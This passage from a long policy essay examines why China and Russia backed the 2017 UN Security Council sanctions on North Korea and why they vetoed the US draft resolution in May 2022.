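These trade figures are weaker evidence than Hong suggests. By March 2018 the Council had banned most of North Korea's exports, so Chinese imports would have collapsed whatever China's reason for applying the resolutions. The later relaxation is also hard to interpret, because in 2018 the danger of war receded and North Korea stopped testing. China would have had reason to relax even if it cared only about the tests. Hong also cites Haley's claim that she used the possibility of an attack to win Chinese and Russian support, so the essay and the Harper's article are not independent sources for it.

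The general danger of war can explain the August vote because it predated Trump's "fire and fury" remark, which came three days after the vote. *China's junior partner* (Rodkiewicz, 2018) cites the American Korea specialist Stephen Noerper, who wrote in May 2017 that tensions were at their highest since 1993–94. In 1994 the Clinton administration had considered bombing North Korea's nuclear complex at Yongbyon. After the July 2017 launches, the United States held air operations with Japan and South Korea and then a live-fire exercise with the South Koreans, according to Mastro. The Chinese and Russian ambassadors both spoke about the use of force on 5 August, the day of the vote. American officials had also used the threat of a pre-emptive attack to win Chinese support in 2009, under a president far more predictable than Trump.

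There is less evidence that fear of war influenced Russia's vote. Rodkiewicz, an analyst at a Warsaw institute, argues that the Kremlin had to consider a possible American attack, and that it feared American success as much as the fighting. A quick victory would have strengthened Russia's main rival, and North Korea's collapse might have forced Russia to intervene alongside China. Yet a few days before the September vote, Vladimir Putin said he did not expect the crisis to become a nuclear war, because common sense would prevail (Reuters). But he may have wanted to calm a regional meeting in Vladivostok, and even a smaller war would have been bad for Russia.

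### Chinese banks and trade

The United States could hurt China by cutting its banks off from the American financial system. A bank that loses this access can no longer make ordinary dollar payments, so even a large Chinese bank has little reason to risk it for North Korean customers. Hong adds that Chinese companies that want to avoid American penalties press their government to help solve the problem, so that they can trade safely. A Council resolution was also easier for Beijing to accept than secondary sanctions, because China negotiates the text of a resolution, whereas Washington alone decides whom to penalise and for what.

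Before the September vote, Mnuchin warned that if the UN did not act, Trump could sign an order, already drafted, to penalise every country that traded with North Korea. Reuters reported the threat on 7 September and put China's share of North Korea's trade at 92 per cent, so there was little doubt that China was the main target. Wang Yi accepted further Council action the same day. No other American economic threat came so close in time to a Chinese concession, but the nuclear test four days earlier fits the timing equally well.

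The other dates fit the theory less well. The Bank of Dandong case came before all three votes, and may have been a warning to larger banks. But the United States penalised more Chinese firms and individuals after China voted for the August resolution, and Trump announced the order on foreign banks ten days after China voted for the September one. If China was voting yes to protect itself from American sanctions, it got little protection in return, yet it voted yes again in December.

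One possible answer is that the Treasury could still choose how far to use its new powers. A Trump administration official told reporters in September that secondary sanctions on Chinese banks were on hold, to give China time to show that it would enforce the UN measures in full. On 12 September, Mnuchin threatened to cut China off from the dollar if it did not follow the sanctions, for which it had already voted. Both statements, which DW reported, concern enforcement, and they suggest that American financial pressure influenced what Chinese banks did after the votes more than it influenced the votes themselves. The Bank of China's caution in 2013 fits the same pattern.

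The threat also had limits. Eduardo Araral, a public policy scholar in Singapore, told DW that the United States could not keep hurting China on trade without hurting itself, because the two economies were so closely tied. Sanctions on every country that traded with North Korea would have hit Chinese companies that American firms depended on. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times was also defiant, asking who had given Washington the right to judge which companies had broken UN resolutions.

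Hong counts secondary sanctions among China's main motives but acknowledges that Trump did not greatly expand them. He considers Washington's hostility to Chinese trade practices in general a more important source of pressure. His example is the Treasury's decision in October 2017 not to label China a currency manipulator, which many observers attributed to the delicate situation in North Korea. That decision came after the year's other sanctions votes, so it could have encouraged only the one in December.

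### Opposition to the tests

China had its own reasons to object to North Korea's weapons. Snyder, a Korea specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, noted that people felt tremors from the September test in Changchun, a Chinese city more than 400 miles away. After earlier tests, the Chinese government had checked air and water in seven provinces and assured the public that it had found no unusual radiation. The weapons could also lead Japan and South Korea to arm themselves further, and they had already given the United States a reason to install the THAAD missile defense system.

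North Korea was also embarrassing China, which regarded it as a junior partner. Hong writes that the first nuclear test, in 2006, reportedly outraged China's leaders because it undid their attempts to show they had the problem under control. By 2017, Xi Jinping had still never met Kim Jong Un, and some prominent Chinese scholars could argue openly for abandoning North Korea in favour of the South. Mastro thought that China may have let the August sanctions pass partly to signal its displeasure, and that it was keen to show other countries it was cooperating.

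The threat was more remote for Russia. Drawing on interviews with Russian officials and diplomats in early 2017, the analyst Alexander Gabuev identified two concerns in *A Russian Perspective on the Impact of Sanctions* (Korea Economic Institute of America, 2017). The Russians feared that a faulty missile might land on their Pacific coast, and that North Korea might sell its technology to other dangerous states or to terrorists. They considered the second risk more serious, and worried less about the first as North Korean missiles became more accurate. Russia also values its position as one of the few recognised nuclear powers, which the spread of nuclear weapons would dilute.

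Unlike the explanations based on Trump, opposition to the tests fits the whole series of votes since 2006, under different US presidents. *Cooperation and Limitations of China's Sanctions on North Korea (2017)*, a journal article published before the three big votes, also looked for the causes of China's cooperation in China's own perceptions, interests and institutions.

This explanation accounts less well for the size of the sanctions. North Korea's two nuclear tests in 2016 were nearer and more alarming to China than a missile designed to reach California, but after those tests China agreed only to a coal ban with a large loophole and then to a cap. In August 2017, after two missile launches and no nuclear test, it accepted a complete ban on North Korean coal, iron and seafood. In December, after another missile launch, it gave up most of its sales of machinery and vehicles to North Korea.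 If China had been responding only to its own alarm, it should have accepted tougher sanctions after the 2016 nuclear tests than after the 2017 missile launches. ICBMs chiefly threatened the United States, and they mainly changed how far Washington might go in response.

Built-up frustration may explain some of the difference. Japan's ambassador told the Council in August that North Korea had carried out two nuclear tests and about 40 ballistic missile launches since January 2016. Each test and launch broke resolutions that China and Russia had supported, and a milder set of sanctions had just failed to stop them. The 2017 launches may have mattered to Beijing as the latest in a series, even if no single one threatened China.

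Neither government seems to have believed that sanctions would make North Korea disarm. Testimony in USIP's *Hearing on China's Relations with North Korea* reported that many in Beijing saw the weapons as a response to American threats and thought it was up to Washington to remove the cause. Gabuev found that officials in Moscow called for denuclearisation in public but privately thought it impossible. The Russian Korea specialist Georgy Toloraya said in March 2017 that North Korea would not stop until it could hit the American west coast. China and Russia could still have voted for sanctions as punishment, but these doubts make it less likely that they did so because they thought the policy would work.

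### Keeping the regime alive

China did not want the North Korean government to fall, which an oil embargo might have caused. The Wall Street Journal, in an article excerpted by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, described China's support for the September sanctions as an attempt to hold back North Korea's weapons without causing the country's collapse. Bloomberg reported, in a story carried by the Kyiv Post, that when China and Russia voted for the sanctions, they also warned Washington not to try to overthrow Kim.

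The bargaining over the text supports this explanation more directly than any speech does. China accepted large losses of trade but resisted on crude oil in every round, and the United States dropped its demands for an oil embargo, the power to board ships by force and a freeze on the North Korean government's assets. The same items kept coming out of the drafts, which suggests that China knew which measures it considered too dangerous. Liu also told the Council that resolution 2371 was not meant to harm trade it did not ban, or food and humanitarian aid. He treated these limits, and the resolution's call for a return to the Six-Party Talks, as something states had to respect as fully as the sanctions.

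China's attachment to the North Korean regime was limited. Mastro's interviews suggested that some Chinese officials and officers could now imagine a future without a North Korean state, and that few of them expected to fight for Kim. Xi had spoken in favour of gradual, peaceful reunification. But China feared a sudden collapse that would leave the United States and South Korea to decide what came next, and that fear is enough to explain its position on oil.

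The wish to protect North Korea cannot by itself explain why China voted yes, because a veto would have protected it better, and China could also have negotiated the weaker text and then abstained. China must have had another reason to prefer a weak resolution to none, and the American threats of war and financial penalties are the most obvious candidates. Because the United States needed China to apply the bans, China could demand more for a yes vote than for an abstention, and the concessions in the text were part of what it received.

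The Asan Forum's *China's Interests, Actors, and the Implementation of Sanctions against North Korea* observes that research on why China approves sanctions rarely connects with research on China's relations with North Korea. Studies of China's approval tend to focus on diplomacy in New York, while studies of the relationship tend to focus on the border, where local officials, traders and soldiers all want different things. A government can approve a resolution for diplomatic reasons and put off the conflict with its domestic interests until it has to enforce the resolution.

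### Russia's reasons

Gabuev's article appeared on 3 August 2017, two days before the first of the three votes, and draws on interviews from February and March, so he could not have fitted his explanation to the outcome. He asked why Moscow supported sanctions that it considered useless and that damaged its own projects. He concluded that the alternatives were worse, and that Russia would support sanctions as long as they kept the United States from using force, trying to overthrow Kim or moving more troops to the region.

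He gave two further reasons. The first was that Russia knew China was the critical power in Korea and could serve most of its own interests by staying close to Chinese policy. The second was that the UN was the only place where Russia had a proper role in decisions on North Korea. If the Council failed to act, the United States would turn to its own sanctions and its allies, and Russia would have no say. A veto in 2017 might therefore have reduced Russian influence. This applies less to China, whose trade gives it influence over North Korea whatever the Council does.

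Sanctions also cost Russia little. Its official trade with North Korea was $83.2 million in 2015, and an unofficial estimate that included trade through third countries put it at about $1 billion. Russia's total exports were worth $285.5 billion in 2016. Moscow had hoped to raise trade with North Korea to about $1 billion by 2020, but DW reported that it fell from about $113 million in 2013 to $77 million in 2016.

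Lukin and Zakharova argue in *Russia-North Korea Economic Ties* that these links should not be dismissed, because together they gave Russia substantial leverage over North Korea when it chose to use it. The most important link was probably North Korean labour. According to Rodkiewicz, the number of work permits Russia issued to North Koreans rose from 21,000 in 2010 to more than 40,000 in 2015, and Russian building firms relied on the workers. This is consistent with the claim that sanctions cost Russia little as a whole, since a loss that barely affected the Russian economy could still be serious for North Korea and for some employers in Vladivostok. Russia bargained hardest over these narrower interests, and won more time to send the workers home and an exemption for its coal project at Rajin.

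The exemption proved to be worth little. Russian Railways had invested about $300 million in the port and the railway line to it. Artyom Lukin, a scholar in Vladivostok, wrote in 38 North's *Russia's Policy Toward North Korea* (2019) that the venture had attracted no major customers since October 2017 because coal companies feared American sanctions. Russia still voted for resolution 2397 in December 2017, which again suggests that the project was a condition of its vote, not the reason for it.

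Lukin's *Russia, China and the Korean Peninsula* described Russia's growing deference to China on Korea well before Trump's election. It attributed this to the 2014 break with the West over Ukraine, which left Moscow more dependent on Beijing. Another Russian scholar, Alexander Lukin, also expected close cooperation with China, but thought Russia would have no major objection to a united Korea (Lukin 2017). Rodkiewicz disagrees about unification. He thinks Russia's fundamental aim is to prevent South Korea from absorbing the North while remaining a US ally, as West Germany did when it absorbed East Germany. On either view, Russia had little reason to oppose China in 2017.

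The most specific evidence that Russia deferred to China is second-hand. Rodkiewicz, citing an article by the Korea specialist Andrei Lankov, reports that Chinese diplomats allegedly urged their Russian colleagues not to delay the August and September sanctions. He takes Russia's approval of them as the clearest sign that it had accepted the role of China's junior partner in Korea. He also says that Russia effectively blocked economic sanctions, or made them voluntary, until the autumn of 2017, and then reversed its position under Chinese influence. The voting record contradicts that last claim, because Russia had supported a compulsory ban on North Korean coal, with exceptions, in March 2016 and a cap on coal that November. Chinese encouragement may have made Russia accept the 2017 resolutions faster, but Russia was not a habitual opponent of sanctions before then.

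Russia did not defer to China on everything. Snyder describes its reaction to the September test as muted and China's as stronger. Russia also had its own complaints about the August text and won its own exemption in September. Wishnick describes the two countries' interests as parallel but not identical. China wanted a buffer against American forces, while Russia wanted recognition as a great power in Asia and a settlement that would eventually allow railways and pipelines to run through North Korea to South Korea. These aims led to the same vote in 2017 as long as Washington seemed ready to act without the Council.

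Haley's demand that the Russians choose sides may have had some effect for a different reason. Rodkiewicz argues that Russia hoped its help on Korea would discourage Washington from isolating it and perhaps win concessions over Ukraine. A lone Russian veto would have damaged that hope and annoyed China. The theory is plausible, but there is little direct evidence of the Kremlin's calculations.

### The conditions behind the yes votes

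The most basic condition for their votes was that North Korea had openly broken rules that China and Russia had themselves voted for, in a way that both opposed. This was true of every round of sanctions from 2006, and on its own it generally led to milder sanctions than those of 2017. Nobody disputed who had launched the missiles or set off the bombs, so the two governments could go straight to bargaining over the punishment.

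The second condition was that blocking a resolution looked riskier than accepting one. The danger of an American attack explains this better than financial pressure does, because it was present before all three votes and both ambassadors spoke about it. Financial pressure probably helped in September, when Mnuchin made his threat depend on what the UN did. But China also needed some reason to believe that agreeing would make it safer, and the "four no's" offered one. Mastro thought Washington should at least promise to keep American forces south of the 38th parallel in return for more Chinese pressure on North Korea, and that even this might not be enough.

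The text also had to leave North Korea enough oil to survive and give the United States no authority to use force. China could block any text that failed on either point, and it used that power in the negotiations. Russia needed the costs to be small and China to support the text. It is hard to say whether Russia would have voted yes without China, because it never faced that choice in 2017.

In 2017 China was willing to keep its disputes with Washington separate from its vote on North Korea. On 7 September South Korea installed the last four launchers of the THAAD missile defence system, and China lodged another stern protest. On the same day Wang Yi agreed that the Council should take further measures against North Korea, and four days later China voted for them. China had failed to stop the THAAD deployment or the military exercises, and the United States had not agreed to its road map.

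## What was in the resolution vetoed in May 2022, and how did it come to a vote?

For more than four years after December 2017, North Korea tested neither a nuclear device nor an ICBM, so the Council did not have to act on its promise to limit oil further. The pause ended on 24 March 2022, when North Korea launched an ICBM. It announced it had fired its new Hwasong-17, but South Korea's defence ministry concluded that the missile was a Hwasong-15, the type that had prompted the December 2017 sanctions. According to Security Council Report's *May 2022 Monthly Forecast* (2022), the ministry thought people in Pyongyang had seen a launch fail on 16 March and the regime wanted a quick success with a missile it could trust. The difference hardly mattered to the Council, because both types have intercontinental range.

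### From the launch to the first draft

The Council met the next day and began by extending the mandate of the Panel of Experts until April 2023. United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate of Expert Panel Overseeing Sanctions* (2022) records that the vote was unanimous. China and Russia were therefore still willing to keep the existing monitoring going, but they would not criticise the launch. The United States proposed a few points for the press, urging North Korea to comply with the resolutions and discuss denuclearisation, and Security Council Report understood that China and Russia opposed even these.

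At the same meeting the American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, announced a resolution to "update and strengthen" the sanctions. Her reason, quoted in Khaleej Times (2022), was that the Council had decided in 2017 to act if North Korea launched another ICBM.

The United States first took its draft to China, as it had in August and December 2017, but this time the talks failed. In early April the American envoy for North Korea, Sung Kim, told reporters that he could not report productive discussions with China or Russia. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said the same week that more sanctions might make the situation worse. The Business Standard's *US pushes UN to cut N Korea oil imports, ban tobacco* reported both remarks. On 12 April the United States sent the draft to all fifteen members anyway.

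### Six weeks of negotiation

At the first round of talks, on 14 April, China and Russia said they did not support the draft. According to Security Council Report, they argued that stronger sanctions would not reduce tension in Korea and would make life harder for North Koreans. Both said they would accept a presidential statement instead, and they promoted their own draft resolution of October 2021, which would have eased the sanctions. They repeated this position in later rounds without discussing the American text, and they apparently stayed away from the last round. Neither circulated a draft of the presidential statement or indicated what it would contain.

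The United States therefore bargained with everyone else. A majority of the other members suggested amendments, and the biggest change they obtained was to the limits on oil. The first draft would have halved the annual limits, to 2 million barrels of crude and 250,000 of refined products. Some members supported this, but others said North Korea was already allowed less oil than it needed and feared that such a large cut would punish the population without harming the weapons programmes. To satisfy them, the United States reduced the cut from 50 to 25 per cent.

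In 2017 the United States weakened its demands on oil mainly to win China's vote. In 2022 it halved its proposed oil cut as a concession to members without a veto, and China's position did not change. The concession still helped Washington, because the two vetoes would have looked less isolated if several elected members had also failed to support the draft.

The same members also improved the humanitarian provisions. The first draft provided for a list of goods that aid organisations could bring in without a separate exemption for each shipment. Some members thought a list of specific items would be too restrictive, so the United States changed it to a list of categories. It also added provisions on COVID-19, which spread through North Korea that spring.

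Thomas-Greenfield said on 3 May that she wanted a vote before the end of the month, according to The Japan Times (2022). The United States held the Council's presidency in May. On 11 May the Council discussed the missiles again. A senior UN official said North Korea had fired more missiles in five months than in the previous two years combined, according to the United Nations' *Uptick in Ballistic Missile Launches on Korean Peninsula*. On 25 May, Korean time, North Korea launched three ballistic missiles, including an ICBM, shortly after President Joe Biden left the region.

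Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, told Reuters that day that he would wait for the final text before commenting, though he doubted UN action would help engage North Korea (SABC News). The United States put the fifth draft in blue on 26 May and called the vote for that afternoon. It skipped the silence procedure, a last period in which members can object before a text counts as agreed. Two permanent members openly opposed the draft, so there was no agreement for the procedure to confirm.

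By calling the vote, the United States broke with its usual practice of putting forward only texts that China would let pass. DW reported that Jenny Town, the director of 38 North, called it "a big mistake" to push for something certain to fail, because any joint statement with China and Russia would have sent North Korea a strong signal. It also reported that one European diplomat, whose government backed the draft, would have waited for a nuclear test. The diplomat's view is more persuasive, because China and Russia had already blocked a few mild points for the press in March, and it is not clear that they would have joined the United States in a useful statement.

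Zhang suggested after the vote that some people had wanted this outcome. The United States did stand to gain from a public veto, because the General Assembly had adopted a rule on 26 April that required it to hold a debate after every veto. But Thomas-Greenfield had announced the resolution a month before the rule existed, so the prospect of a debate cannot explain why she began pursuing it.

### What the draft would have changed

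The *Special Report of the United Nations Security Council* (2022) includes the full draft, numbered S/2022/431. The table leaves out the draft's paragraphs on hacking and computer services.

| Paragraphs | Subject | Rule in force | Vetoed draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Missiles | No launches that use ballistic missile technology | Also no cruise missiles or other systems able to deliver nuclear weapons |
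| 5, annexes I and II | Sanctions list | – | One person and three organisations added |
| 8–11, annex III | Nuclear and missile goods | Existing control lists | Updated lists and new items, from vacuum pumps to gloves for radioactive material |
| 12–15, annex IV | Ships | Penalties spread over three resolutions | One set of penalties; five more ships lose their registration and access to ports |
| 16 | Crude oil | 4 million barrels a year | 3 million |
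| 17 | Refined oil | 500,000 barrels a year | 375,000 |
| 18 | North Korean exports | Most already banned | Also mineral fuels, oils and waxes, and clocks and watches |
| 19 | Tobacco | Sales to North Korea allowed | Complete ban |
| 23 | Impounded ships | Release after six months if the committee agrees | Release after three months if the state holding the ship reports adequate safeguards |
| 25 | Workers abroad | States must send them home | The duty applies whatever visa they hold |
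| 34–35 | Humanitarian aid | Exemptions case by case | Package exemptions for COVID-19 aid; a list of exempt categories |

The draft was milder than the resolutions of 2017. It would have reduced North Korea's permitted oil supply from 4.5 million barrels a year to about 3.4 million. Measured against the American estimate of what the country imported before the caps, the total cut would have risen from 47 to 60 per cent. The tobacco ban attracted attention because Kim Jong Un is a heavy smoker. But the draft contained nothing comparable to the earlier bans on coal, textiles and machinery, and by 2022 there was little legal trade left to ban.

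Most of the new listings concerned people and firms that had helped North Korea evade existing bans. Kim Su Il, a representative in Vietnam of the party department that oversees missile development, had exported coal and titanium ore. The Namgang Trading Corporation had sent workers to Russia, Nigeria and the Middle East. Haegumgang, another trading company, had a $6 million contract with a firm in Mozambique for missiles, radar and tank repairs, and a €10.5 million contract to repair air defence equipment in Tanzania. The third organisation was the Lazarus Group, a group of hackers. The five ships had repeatedly delivered refined oil that nobody reported to the committee on time.

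Some paragraphs would have loosened the rules. Under resolution 2397, a state that had impounded a ship could not release it until the 1718 Committee agreed. Paragraph 23 of the draft would have let the state decide on release itself after three months, once it had consulted the flag state and told the committee what it had done to prevent further smuggling. If the ship offended again, the committee would have had to have it struck from its flag state's register and banned from ports. The change would have made seizing a ship less burdensome for a port.

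The humanitarian list was less generous than it appeared. The committee would have had ten months to draw it up and would then have reviewed it every 180 days, with the list lapsing unless the committee renewed it. Because the committee decides by consensus, any one member could have blocked the list at the start or ended it at a review. The United States could therefore have withdrawn the concession alone, and China or Russia could also have obstructed it. Aid organisations would also have had to notify the committee in advance of each delivery and its route.

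The draft also omitted two things that had mattered to China and Russia in 2017. It made a general commitment to dialogue but did not repeat the Council's support for the Six-Party Talks. It also did not mention the port of Rajin. The ban in paragraph 18 covered mineral fuels, a customs category that includes coal, "whether or not originating in the territory of the DPRK". Read literally, this could have stopped the Russian coal shipments through Rajin that Moscow had protected in all three 2017 resolutions. Russia therefore had an obvious amendment to request if it wanted to negotiate, but there is no public sign that it raised the point.

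### Did the 2017 promise oblige the Council to act?

Thomas-Greenfield told the Council that North Korea had launched 23 ballistic missiles since the start of the year, six of them ICBMs, and was preparing a nuclear test. She said the Council had responded to none of this, despite its commitment in the trigger clause of resolution 2397. Members who now wanted a presidential statement, she said, had earlier refused even press statements, saying these might escalate tension, and North Korea had taken the silence as "a green light". She argued that only a resolution could deliver what the Council had promised.

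After the vote she said that the threat was as grave as at the time of the unanimous votes of 2016 and 2017, the Council's mandate was the same, and the United States was still offering talks without preconditions and help against COVID-19. The only change, she said, was that two permanent members refused to do their job. She added that they had declined to engage with a text that had been circulating for nine weeks. That figure must include the early talks with China, since most members had seen the text for little more than six weeks.

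Her count of six ICBM launches is higher than some others. Security Council Report called the 25 May launch only the second ICBM test of the year. The difference probably comes from tests in which the missile did not fly its full range. In *We should urgently consider updated sanctions*, her 25 March speech as British ambassador, Woodward also condemned tests of "new ICBM capabilities" on 27 February and 5 March. The UN Panel of Experts later counted six ICBM tests in the first half of the year, as the United States did. The trigger clause covers launches that contribute to developing an ICBM, so the wider count is the right one here, although a single launch was enough to trigger the promise.

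Zhang did not deny that the Council had committed to act, but he said that members should decide what action to take through consultations and that no single member could dictate it. China had proposed a presidential statement, which he said most members supported and only the United States had refused. He also objected to the oil cuts, which he thought would not affect the nuclear issue and would "sever a lifeline" for ordinary people.

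His first argument is weak because UN Security Council resolution 2397 promised to restrict oil further, not just to "take action". The members had therefore settled the kind of action in 2017, with China's vote. A presidential statement imposes no sanctions, so it could not have kept this promise however strongly China worded it.

Zhang had a stronger case about the size of the cut, which the clause did not specify. China could have offered 5 per cent and still have honoured its vote. Neither China nor Russia is known to have proposed any figure. Thomas-Greenfield also told the Council that she had never seen a draft of the presidential statement. She said that China, when pressed, would accept only an update to the list of controlled weapons goods, which the Council could already make under earlier resolutions. Zhang spoke once more after this but did not respond to the point.

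The United States, for its part, overstated the 2017 commitment. Thomas-Greenfield described it as a commitment to take "further measures", which made it sound as if the Council was obliged to adopt the whole draft. Only paragraphs 16 and 17, on crude and refined oil, cite the trigger clause and would have carried it out. The tobacco ban, the new listings and the ban on cruise missiles rested at most on the Council's weaker "determination" to take significant measures. A government could have accepted its obligation on oil and rejected most of the rest.

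Japan was not a member in 2022, but it had presided over the Council when it adopted resolution 2397. Its ambassador, Ishikane Kimihiro, said that the Council had agreed to restrict oil further if North Korea launched an ICBM, and that all the permanent members had accepted this. But the United States did not ask for an equally firm promise about the next launch. Paragraph 39 of its draft expressed only the Council's "determination to take further significant measures". It did not use the word "decides" or mention oil. The 2017 clause would have stayed in force.

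### The thirteen votes in favour

Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members voted for the draft, and China and Russia voted against it. The supporters were Albania, France, Ireland, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States, along with seven countries that do not belong to the Western alliance: Brazil, Gabon, Ghana, India, Kenya, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates. The votes of those seven make it hard to describe the draft as a purely Western project, although India and the Emirates did not explain theirs at the meeting.

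Several of these governments doubted that sanctions were working. At the March meeting, Mexico had said that they were not, and Gabon had asked the Council to learn from their failure. On 26 May, Kenya's ambassador, Martin Kimani, regretted the "policy of protracted sanctions", which he said caused extensive suffering, and asked for a review of the sanctions. He also thanked the members who had sought a presidential statement. This partly supports Zhang's claim that a statement had backing beyond China and Russia, but Kimani wanted any agreed message to be strong enough to send a clear signal, and he voted for the American text.

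Brazil's ambassador, Ronaldo Costa Filho, shared the worry about indefinite sanctions, but said the Council would become irrelevant if it did not respond to breaches of its own decisions. He praised the United States for negotiating openly and taking other members' concerns into account. Ghana asked for help in reopening a banking channel for UN aid agencies in North Korea, and Gabon called for a return to talks.

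These members voted yes despite having objections similar to those of China and Russia, so their votes did not show confidence in sanctions. They had used the negotiations to reduce the oil cut and widen the exemptions, whereas China and Russia did not try to change the text, although they had much more power to do so.

### The General Assembly debate

The General Assembly discussed the vetoes on 8 June 2022. It was the first debate under resolution 76/262, which requires the Assembly's president to call a meeting within ten working days of any veto and invites the Council to submit a report beforehand. The Assembly had adopted the rule by consensus after Russia vetoed Council action on its invasion of Ukraine. DW's *In landmark UN meeting, China and Russia defend veto* (2022) described the meeting's value as almost entirely symbolic. The Assembly cannot overturn a veto, and the Council's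 report was a short account of the vote with the draft and minutes attached.

Zhang and the Russian delegate, Anna Evstigneeva, largely repeated what their governments had said in May. Zhang was more specific about what he wanted from the United States, suggesting that it could ease some sanctions and end its joint military exercises. North Korea had not taken part in the Council's meeting, but in the Assembly its ambassador, Kim Song, claimed a right to self-defence and asked why the Council never condemned American missile tests, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Holds Landmark Debate on Security Council’s Veto of Draft Text*.

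Syria supported the vetoes and complained that sanctions chiefly harmed ordinary people. Many other countries criticised the vetoes or called on North Korea to stop its tests. Singapore, which is not a treaty ally of the United States, asked Council members to return in good faith to the consensus they had maintained since 2006. South Korea said that North Korea had fired eight more ballistic missiles the previous weekend, the most it had fired in a single day, which brought the year's total to 31 by the American count. The launches undermined the argument that North Korea would show restraint if the Council did, though a resolution might not have prevented them either.

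The American delegate, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, called the two governments' explanations "not credible". He also said he hoped the vetoes did not reflect the "no limits" partnership that China and Russia had declared in February, three weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. A Chinese diplomat, Wu Jianjian, used his right of reply to reject such comments as "presumptuous" and said China's vote had been "entirely reasonable".

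## Why did China and Russia refuse in 2022 what they had accepted in 2017?

China and Russia had several complaints about the 2022 resolution, but they had made many of the same ones in 2017 and voted for the sanctions anyway. Their policy changed in 2018, when North Korea stopped its long-range tests and began talks with the United States. From then on they asked the Council to relax the sanctions. It is harder to explain why they did not return to their earlier policy when North Korea resumed ICBM launches.

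### What the ambassadors said

Zhang Jun and Vassily Nebenzia defended the vetoes with much the same arguments. They told the Council on 26 May 2022 that sanctions had failed, that the United States had not responded to the steps North Korea took in 2018, that new sanctions would be inhumane during a COVID-19 outbreak, and that American alliances were making Asia more dangerous.

Nebenzia called new sanctions "a dead end". He had a point, since North Korea had kept building weapons through sixteen years of sanctions. But Russian officials already thought sanctions useless in early 2017, and Russia then voted for three more rounds, so this belief cannot explain the change. Sanctions may also have achieved more than he suggested. In September 2018 the US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, told the Council that they had helped bring about that year's diplomacy. According to the United Nations'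 *Bright Future Awaits If Democratic People's Republic of Korea Fulfils Promises*, he also accused some Council members of taking in new North Korean workers despite the ban. If he meant China and Russia, they had helped weaken the sanctions they later called a failure.

The humanitarian argument is stronger. The American draft itself cited UN findings that over 40 per cent of North Koreans were undernourished and 70 per cent lacked secure access to food. Nebenzia added that medicines had been short before the pandemic and that banking restrictions kept North Koreans from buying consumer goods. Yet China and Russia had rejected the draft on 14 April, about a month before North Korea announced its COVID-19 outbreak, so the outbreak cannot have been their original reason. Ghana's ambassador pointed out that North Korea had still not accepted millions of vaccine doses. North Korea's own border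 closure had also cut its supplies. *The Failed UN Security Council Resolution on North Korea* (Haggard, 2022) cites the Panel of Experts' finding that illicit fuel deliveries fell to practically nothing in the first nine months of 2021.

Zhang said the proposed oil cuts would hurt ordinary people, but China had accepted much larger cuts in 2017. By the American estimate, that year's resolutions reduced North Korea's annual oil supply by 4 million barrels, while the 2022 draft would have removed another 1.125 million. His objection is more consistent than it looks from these totals, because 1 million of the barrels to be cut in 2022 were crude. In 2017 China agreed to deep cuts in refined oil but would not let the Council reduce crude below its existing level. The 2022 draft would have done so for the first time. China could have proposed a cut in refined oil alone, which would have satisfied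 the trigger clause, but there is no sign that it did.

The argument about alliances was the broadest. Both ambassadors criticised AUKUS, the 2021 pact under which the United States and Britain are to help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines. Zhang also objected to American hypersonic weapons, sales of cruise missiles, military exercises and a foreign politician's call for nuclear sharing with Washington. But China and Russia first proposed easing the sanctions in 2019, before AUKUS. And China voted for the sanctions in 2017 even though the United States was then installing the THAAD missile defence system in South Korea, much closer to China than any Australian submarine base.

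In 2017 China protested about THAAD and negotiated over North Korea separately. In 2022, however, Zhang told the Council that "the crux of the matter" was whether anyone wanted to use Korea as a chess piece in an "Indo-Pacific strategy", the American policy of strengthening alliances and partnerships in Asia. On that view, voting for the resolution would have meant helping the United States in its rivalry with China.

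### Singapore and Hanoi

The complaint that Washington had not answered North Korea's concessions goes back to the diplomacy of 2018. North Korea announced a moratorium on nuclear and long-range missile tests in April and later blew up its nuclear test site. Kim Jong Un, who had never met Xi Jinping before, visited China three times that year.

Kim and Donald Trump met in Singapore on 12 June and signed a short statement, the *Joint Statement of President Donald J. Trump* (White House, 2018). Both countries agreed to establish new relations, try to build a lasting peace, and recover the remains of prisoners of war and missing soldiers. North Korea agreed to "work toward complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula", and Trump promised unspecified security guarantees. The statement did not define denuclearisation, set a timetable or mention sanctions, so each side could later argue that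 the other had to act next.

Within hours of the Singapore summit between Trump and Kim, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Geng Shuang suggested that the Council could ease its sanctions on North Korea, as Wong reported in *After Trump-Kim summit, China says sanctions against North Korea could be eased*. Chinese officials cited the Council's promise to adjust the sanctions in light of North Korea's compliance, but *Chinese Views of the Singapore Summit* found that authoritative Chinese sources struggled somewhat to explain the government's position.

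The disagreement was public by September, when Pompeo told a Council meeting that enforcement must continue until denuclearisation was final and verified. North Korea would therefore have had to give up its whole programme before it got any relief. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, then asked the Council to consider using its provisions for lifting sanctions. Russia's, Sergey Lavrov, said that negotiations were "a two-way street" and that he would propose a resolution.

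Trump and Kim met again in Hanoi in February 2019 and failed to agree. Trump said North Korea had demanded the removal of all sanctions. North Korea's foreign minister, Ri Yong Ho, said his country had asked for only partial relief, from the measures that harmed the civilian economy. North Korea would in return have permanently dismantled the plants at Yongbyon that made plutonium and enriched uranium, with American experts watching, according to CNN's *North Korea asked for only a partial lifting of sanctions at summit* (2019).

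The two accounts differ less than they seem to. According to USIP, Ri was asking for relief from five resolutions passed in 2016 and 2017. Nearly all the bans on ordinary trade date from those years, so North Korea would have recovered much of its economy while remaining under an arms embargo. In return, it would have given up one important site but kept its other facilities and existing warheads. USIP adds that Trump made a request unrelated to Yongbyon. Haggard blames both leaders, because Kim's delegation was unprepared to discuss its offer in detail and Trump had little interest in the substance.

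### The drafts of 2019 and 2021

With the talks stalled, North Korea gave Washington until the end of 2019 to make concessions. On 16 December China and Russia circulated a draft resolution to ease the sanctions. The Moscow Times' *China and Russia propose lifting some UN sanctions on N Korea* (2019) reported that the draft would have lifted the bans on exporting statues, seafood and textiles and on North Koreans working abroad. It would also have exempted rail and road projects between the two Koreas and cancelled the order to send North Korean workers home by 22 December.

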